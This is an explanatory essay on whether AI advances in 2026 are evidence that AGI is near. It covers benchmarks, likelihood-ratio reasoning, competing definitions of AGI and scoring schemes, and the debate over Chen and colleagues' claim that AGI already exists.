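# Are Recent AI Advances Evidence That Artificial General Intelligence Is Near, and What Would It Mean for Solving Problems?

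## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of thinking tasks people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. In the 1990s only a small community of researchers took AGI seriously. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that one of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people who talked of building thinking machines were seen as cranks. By 2026 the heads of some of the largest technology companies were saying that AGI was close or had already arrived.

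In September of that year, Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, closed a press briefing on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted the claim and predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). A similar dispute followed in November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI well beyond human ability. Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence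 is arriving’* (2026) describes the uproar that followed. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk said superintelligence had already arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there is still no car that can drive itself anywhere without a human, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

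LeCun's reply did not dispute the proof. The two camps mostly accept the same results about the same systems, but they disagree about what those results imply for the other things people can do. Some researchers see merit in both readings. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026). Alpöge's announcement six months later cast doubt on the claim about breakthroughs.

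### Fast, smart and general

The question is hard to answer partly because "intelligence" covers at least two abilities. Here, a system is fast if it carries out a known procedure quickly, and smart if it finds a procedure for an unfamiliar problem. LeCun means the second ability when he says, paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know."

A pocket calculator adds only speed, because people worked out how to do long multiplication centuries ago. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, points out that a hundred years ago most people would have counted quick calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence, and that people stopped counting them once computers had both.

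Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second. For each move open to it, it tried the possible replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on several moves ahead. It scored the positions at the end of each line with a formula that engineers and chess masters had worked out, based on factors such as material and the safety of the king. It then played the move that led to the best score against the best defence. Programmers had known this method for decades, and IBM mostly made it faster.

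That recipe failed for the board game Go, because Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess and nobody could write a good formula for who is ahead. AlphaGo, built by the London laboratory DeepMind, learned to judge positions through training and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One neural network (a kind of program described below) proposed a few promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A search then followed only the promising lines, so AlphaGo could examine thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. The first version learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the versions that had beaten the best human players, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* Because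 no person supplied its way of judging a position, AlphaGo Zero is smart by the definition above, but only at Go.

A third property, separate from the other two, is how many subjects a system can handle. Musser contrasts calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but "barely articulate". A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer, reason and act. A single LLM can translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a program. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks this breadth already made the early LLMs AGI. Most people who use the term require both breadth and a high level of ability.

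Speed and intelligence are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s by reducing it to a very large number of cases and having a computer check them all. The humans found the procedure, and the computer carried it out quickly. But suppose a machine generates thousands of candidate approaches to a problem, tests each one and keeps the one that works. It relies largely on speed, yet it produces a procedure that nobody had. After using Astra, Goertzel concluded that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. That may well be right about his own work, but it might not hold for a problem that no human has solved.

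### How a current system is made and used

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

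Predicting the next word is a narrow task in form, but Agüera y Arcas argues that doing it well takes much more than grammar. For example, having some representation of chemistry helps a great deal in continuing a chemistry textbook correctly. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is more critical of this process because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first.

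Pre-training produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions well. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its outputs. The important addition for the advances of the past two years has been "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards", which rewards the model on problems where its work can be checked. As Wiblin (2026) describes it in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by running the code to see whether it passes its tests. Training then strengthens whatever the model did on the attempts that succeeded or made progress.

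This is close to how AlphaGo Zero learned, with passing a test in place of winning a game. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so human skill sets no obvious limit on its ability. The method does need a way to check answers, though, and a sum is much easier to check than a business strategy. Wiblin reports a common observation in the field that the amount of feedback available in a domain seems to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. Programming provides plenty of feedback. AI companies have also worked harder on code than on any other skill, because programmers are expensive and better coding models help the companies with their own research. As one would expect, such training has produced jagged abilities, meaning that models are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy.

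A reasoning model is an LLM trained by trial and reward to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, which takes more computation for each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle as an example: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? A model without reasoning steps immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. According to the same report, progress during 2025 came increasingly from this extra computation and from the later stages of training, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from making models bigger.

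The system described so far only produces text. An agent is a model that is given tools and a goal and takes many actions in a row without a person directing each one. The software that makes this possible is called the harness (some authors say "scaffolding"). The harness sends the model the goal and a description of the tools. The model writes a request, such as to run a program or open a web page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the harness stops it.

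Small gains in reliability matter a lot in such a loop. If a task takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide, but it fits Wiblin's account of late 2025, when programmers who had found agents useless discovered within a couple of months that they could hand over whole projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, this happened because the models had become less likely to fail at any given step, not because they had gained a new kind of ability.

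### Benchmarks, and what makes a result evidence

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be exam questions, programming jobs or unfamiliar video games. Scores make it easier to compare systems, but they can mislead. If the questions have leaked into the training text, a model may be recalling answers rather than working them out. The tasks may also be tidier than real work. Scores also depend on the harness used to run the model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark with the organiser's standard harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between requests.

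Even a sound score covers only what the benchmark tests. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) conclude in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on particular tasks, however impressive, "is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence." They are right that such success doesn't prove general intelligence. But a result that falls well short of proof can still be a reason to change one's mind somewhat, and the claim that AGI is near needs less support than the claim that it has already arrived.

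What makes an advance evidence that AGI is near is that it is more probable if AGI is near than if it is not. It isn't enough for the advance to fit the hypothesis. It has to fit better than it fits the rival, which is why Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* speaks of evidence supporting a claim by undermining its competitors. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The rule for using it is short:

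new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. They then see a result that is twice as probable if AGI is near as if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.5, which is a probability of about 33%. Even a spectacular result would leave the probability at 20% if it were equally probable either way, because the ratio would be 1.

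The strength of evidence depends on the ratio between an event's probabilities on the two views, not on how surprising the event is. An event with a probability of 80% on one view and 40% on the other has a ratio of 2, and so does an event with probabilities of 2% and 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, working from evidence published before December 2025, listed mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result that Wiblin counts among the year's main pieces of evidence. The experts were wrong about mathematics, but how much this should raise anyone's estimate for AGI depends on why the model succeeded. If reward on checkable problems would have produced great mathematics whether or not it leads to general ability, the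 ratio is not far above 1. If finding an unfamiliar proof draws on the same ability that people use to solve any new problem, the ratio could be large.

Failures also count as evidence. If we would expect self-driving cars that can go anywhere to probably exist by now with AGI near, their absence has a ratio below 1. A ratio of one half would lower the 20% to 11%. Ratios can be multiplied only when the results are independent. Two independent results with a ratio of 2 each would raise 20% to 50%, but five theorems produced by the same training method are closer to one observation than to five.

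The announcements should be judged the same way as the theorems. OpenAI sells models, and Jensen Huang, who also said that AGI had arrived, runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI. Both would have commercial reasons to say this under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio for their statements is close to 1. LeCun is developing a rival to today's language models, so his doubts about them are also about as likely under either hypothesis.

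## What "artificial general intelligence" means

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so "AGI is near" can be one of them only if it is clear what would make it true. According to the AGI Society, neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI in their September 2026 announcements, and there is no generally accepted test.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the term in 2001 as the title for a book by Goertzel. The many definitions proposed since then differ mainly over which tasks count, which people a system is compared with, and whether it has to do the work or only be capable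 of it.

### Intelligence as a formula

The most abstract proposal predates LLMs. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and gets a dollar if the guess was right. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this mould. The agent's intelligence is then

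Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far;
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that pay out a total reward of at most 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1;
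- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit;
- Υ(π) is the resulting score.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this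 appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force here because the weights fall so steeply that very simple environments dominate the score, and a complex one such as running a hospital counts for very little.

Nobody can compute the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, one would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some of these programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. A computer can therefore find shorter programs but can't confirm that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

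The formula also contains nothing about people, so no particular value of Υ marks the human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the formula only to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum. For AGI, it uses an informal standard instead, roughly the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks.

### Definitions by work and by level

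OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." Business Standard splits this into two requirements. The system must be capable across different kinds of work and autonomous enough to do that work without a person directing every action. The definition is appealing because economists already measure work. But "most" could refer to hours, wages or the number of occupations, and the "humans" could be average workers or the best ones.

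Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, raise two other problems. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. And laws or public opposition might keep a system from doing valuable work that it is able to do. They think a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it. Their framework, *Levels of AGI*, grades systems by performance and generality.

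| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar LLMs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
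| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is harder than it sounds because the system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. It would likewise need to translate Hungarian about as well as a typical Hungarian translator and draft contracts about as well as a typical lawyer. No human reaches that level in more than a few such skills.

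Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the framework's treatment of systems as either narrow or general and propose five degrees of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the framework highly for being explicit about generality and autonomy, but notes that it has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. That leaves a company that builds AI with a lot of discretion over when to declare that it has reached a level.

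Legg prefers a plainer standard, and has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. His "minimal AGI" is a system that just meets this standard. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. "Typically" means that the system need not match Einstein, but it isn't AGI if it fails at a mental task that most people can do. The childishly easy tasks that Walsh expects Astra to fail would therefore be a serious problem for the claim under Legg's definition. They would hardly matter under OpenAI's definition unless they were paid work.

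Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, propose a way to check. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). The system takes the same tests, under the same conditions, as a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, using questions that developers have not seen. This produces a profile of where the system falls in the human range on each faculty. They think a system above the median on all ten would be likely to perform well in many real situations.

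This standard is also stricter than it looks. If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one tend to do well on others, so the actual share is larger, but it is surely well below half. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Hassabis and the 1911 test

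Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, sets a higher standard. He defines AGI as "the system that can exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can," according to The News' *New AGI benchmark*. Those abilities include Einstein's, so Hassabis suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

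The test has two strengths. It calls for a new theory rather than an answer to someone else's question, and the correct theory is known, so the graders would not have to argue about whether the discovery was important. But it would be hard to run cleanly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system could fail for lack of data, and a single later document in the training set could give the answer away. Starting from 1911 would also give the system clues, because by then Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

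It also tests only one ability, at a level almost no human reaches. A system could pass it and still be unable to follow a film or notice that a colleague is upset. It makes more sense as a test for the hardest part of Hassabis's definition than as a substitute for the whole definition.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put a number on AGI. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known sceptics. The paper defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its mental abilities. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together.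 It takes ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth 10 points, so a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
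| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, which is why both figures circulate. The paper divides each ability into narrower ones and gives sample questions, which anyone can grade by hand. To test memory storage, a tester might introduce the system to someone and ask for the person's name the next day, or ask it to summarise the ending of a draft it read the day before. Both models could retrieve a great deal from their training, but they stored nothing new and scored zero on every test of this kind.

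Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and deliberately leave out economic value. They mention press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

The weights are open to argument, as they admit. Planning, for example, is worth one point, the same as reacting quickly to a single stimulus. A bigger problem for judging the advances of 2026 is that GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. The questions run from arithmetic to calculus, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher than one that could pass a good school exam. This follows from taking a well-educated adult as the standard, but it means the most famous results of the year cannot directly change the score.

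Adding up the points also lets high scores in some abilities offset a zero in another. Suppose system A scores 100%, 100%, 100% and 0% on four abilities, and system B scores 75% on all four. Both have an ordinary average of 75%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is also 75% for B but 0% for A, because multiplying by zero gives zero. If A's lowest score rose to 1%, its geometric mean would jump to about 32%, while its ordinary average would rise only to 75.25%.

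Which average is right depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it mostly can't, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

average(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores on a scale from 0 to 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's measure is the average of the results over all p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

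To avoid dividing by zero, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This choice strongly affects one intermediate result, GPT-5's geometric mean, which Fourati reports as 16%. It would be about 31% with a floor of one thousandth, and zero with a true zero. The headline figure is much less sensitive, falling only from 24% to about 22% with a true zero.

Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the percentages come from different scales, and there is no reason 20% on one should correspond to 20% on the other.

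Fourati also considers what happens if GPT-5's memory storage score rises from zero to 30% and nothing else changes. The ordinary average rises by only three points, while the geometric mean rises from zero to about 55%. Most of the difference between the two averages therefore comes from a single ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues list results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website, though the models of 2026 are certainly better at several of the ten abilities. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects that the later GPT-5.4 would do better inside an agent harness, especially on memory, because a harness can save notes and return them to the model the next day. Researchers disagree about whether this should count. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, because that is what people use. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and search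 tools as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability, and they doubt that such workarounds can cope with weeks of accumulated experience. A fair compromise might be to accept notes if the system does as well with them as a person does from memory, which could be tested.

### Hard cases

The definitions differ on whether the kinds of system that exist now, or might exist soon, count as AGI. Under all of them, a pocket calculator does not count and a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would.

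Suppose a system can prove famous theorems but cannot remember yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues would score it at most 90%, but they compare such a system to a person with amnesia and for this reason advise against relying on the total. It would probably miss Morris and colleagues' Competent level too, because they treat learning new skills as a prerequisite for generality. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on the job, since a tax return can be done in one sitting but managing a team for a year cannot. The system might pass the 1911 test, since a single run could be long enough to work out a theory, yet fail Hassabis's definition, because humans can remember yesterday.

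A human parallel is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still converse and reason, and his IQ was above average, but he could not live independently. Most people would say he was intelligent but couldn't do much of what other adults do. Anyone defining AGI has to choose whether to measure intelligence or the ability to do what other adults do.

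A system that does any office job but no manual work meets the definitions of Legg, Morris and Hendrycks, who all set physical tasks aside. It meets the charter's definition only if office work makes up most economically valuable work, which depends on how one counts. Brockman's own standard seems narrower than the charter's. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he describes an AI that can handle almost any intellectual task done on a computer. Marcus, by contrast, once proposed five tests for AGI that included working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

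Whether AGI is measured against a typical adult or the best experts makes the biggest practical difference. A machine equal to a typical adult would be a historic achievement and could do much ordinary work, but a typical adult does not discover drugs or design reactors. Much of what people hope AGI will do in science assumes expert ability. Some definitions require it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one under which an AI must beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Genewein and colleagues think a system that only equalled human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything.

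### Superintelligence and consciousness

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a much higher standard than AGI. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every human at a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues go further and compare ASI with organisations. Their ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

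AGI and superintelligence are easy to confuse because AI systems have uneven abilities. By the time a system reaches the human level on its weakest abilities, it will already be superhuman on many others. But being superhuman at mathematics alone doesn't make a system superintelligent, just as AlphaFold's superhuman predictions don't make it superintelligent. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Wang and Musk used the word "superintelligence" for a result in one field.

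Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, is also separate from AGI. None of the main definitions requires it, and Morris and colleagues exclude it on purpose, partly because scientists do not agree on how to detect it in a machine. A system could in principle do every task these definitions list without feeling anything, and a mouse, which very probably feels pain, would score close to zero on all of the tests. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, however, that many people who now use the term AGI really mean superintelligence, or want to know whether a machine has a soul.

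### How the definition moves the date

AGI already exists if a system only has to be general and its level of ability hardly matters. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in 2023, while Morris and colleagues gave the same LLMs the more modest label of Emerging AGI. In the spring of 2026, Huang also concluded that AGI had arrived, but he used a different standard. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI agent could already create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that this was good enough. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

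Legg thinks his minimal AGI had not arrived by September 2026 but is quite likely within a few years. Hassabis's version cannot come earlier, because a system with all human cognitive abilities also has the typical ones. AGI is furthest away under definitions that require machines to have taken over most paid work, including manual work. Someone would have to design capable robots, build them in very large numbers and get permission to use them, and employers would have to reorganise around them. That could take decades even if the necessary software existed tomorrow.

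The same evidence can also be strong for one definition and weak for another. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, it would be considerably more likely that some system will soon pass the 1911 test, since both require ideas that nobody has supplied. The proof would make much less difference to the chance that a robot will soon be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen.

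## The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, seven months before Brockman spoke of an "AGI era", *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), in which four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued that AGI already existed. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and David Danks studies the ethics and policy of AI.

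Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar claim in 2023. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared the LLMs of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. Chen and colleagues claim more than this, because they think current models are good at a wide range of tasks as well as able to attempt them. Their argument has four premises:

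1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains.
3. We attribute general intelligence to other people because of how they behave, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current LLMs behave in ways that would be more than enough for us to call a person generally intelligent.

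If all four are true, current LLMs have general intelligence.

The argument depends on the premise that individual people have general intelligence, even though none of them has mastered every subject. If a physicist who speaks one language and can't draw has general intelligence, then general intelligence doesn't require mastery of everything. Chen told Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." For similar reasons, the four researchers don't require perfection or a brain-like design. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't.

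Chen and colleagues sort the evidence about machines into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think that models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026 and that the third is unnecessary for AGI, since very few people reach it.

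### What the Turing test can show

Turing proposed his test in 1950 as "the imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this experiment with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. (Benjamin Bergen is a cognitive scientist at the same university as Leon Bergen.) Interrogators had five minutes and a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other. Over 1,023 games, they picked the machine as the human at these rates:

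| System | Picked as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

A machine that people could not tell from a human would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. They were not just guessing, because they would then have picked ELIZA about half the time too. The experiment therefore shows that an LLM can pass for a person in a short casual conversation, which is roughly what the lowest tier requires.

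The result shows much less about intelligence. Telling GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture doubled its score without making it any more capable. Without those instructions, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants, although GPT-4.5 can write a working program and ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions.

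This is partly because the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo. Some correctly identified the human because that person didn't know something any AI would know, so a machine may have to hide its abilities to pass.

A fluent imitator without general intelligence would probably have passed too, so this result is only weak evidence of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar point with Eugene Goostman, a much simpler chatbot that persuaded some judges in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old boy. Passing a test with expert interrogators and several hours of questions would be much stronger evidence. But Chen and colleagues can accept all this, because the Turing test is only the lowest of their tiers.

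### Disputes about the definition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that recent claims that AGI is already here succeed only by weakening the term. They regard definitions based on economically useful work as one of the recent changes. Such definitions are not entirely new, however, because Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. They are right that unfamiliar situations were central to Legg and Hutter's account, and a list of exam results is little evidence of how a system would handle them.

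A second objection is that Chen and colleagues use two standards. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story found it puzzling that they start from "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" but call it an anthropocentric bias when critics say that intelligence needs a body.

Their replies to other objections have a similar problem. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. To the objection that LLMs don't set their own goals, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it answered only when asked. These examples suggest that a mind can be intelligent without moving or taking the initiative, but they don't show that it could do almost all human cognitive tasks, some of which involve deciding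 what to do next without a prompt. Another commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals.

The comparison with individuals also excuses only some gaps. People differ in their specialised skills, and nobody speaks every language, so it is reasonable not to demand every language from a machine. But nearly all adults can remember yesterday's conversation and learn a new job over a few months, and the comparison does not excuse a machine that lacks abilities like these. The best reply may be a case like Henry Molaison's. He lost the ability to form lasting memories, but most people would say he kept his general intelligence. If they are right, general intelligence requires less than many people expect from AGI.

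In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects to the definition itself. He argues that it is circular, because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. Listing the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, easily fixes this. Feser also argues that the definition can't distinguish intelligence from an imitation of it. In the same way, someone who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that a nugget isn't pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Mathematics and language are results of that capacity, so a machine might produce the same results without having it.

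### Behaviour and mechanism

Chen and colleagues say that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". Instead, we use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever explanation would best account for what we observe. If a colleague keeps solving new problems, the best explanation is usually that she is intelligent.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, objects that something with no intelligence could produce the same outputs. He imagines a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. Such a table couldn't exist in practice, because 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^400 possible sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But Maudlin argues that the table would behave well without being intelligent, so intelligence cannot simply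 be good behaviour.

This refutes any definition of intelligence purely in terms of outputs, but it is a weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence. An LLM fits on ordinary computer hardware, so we know that it isn't a look-up table of this kind and must produce its answers in some more compact way. Maudlin replies that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

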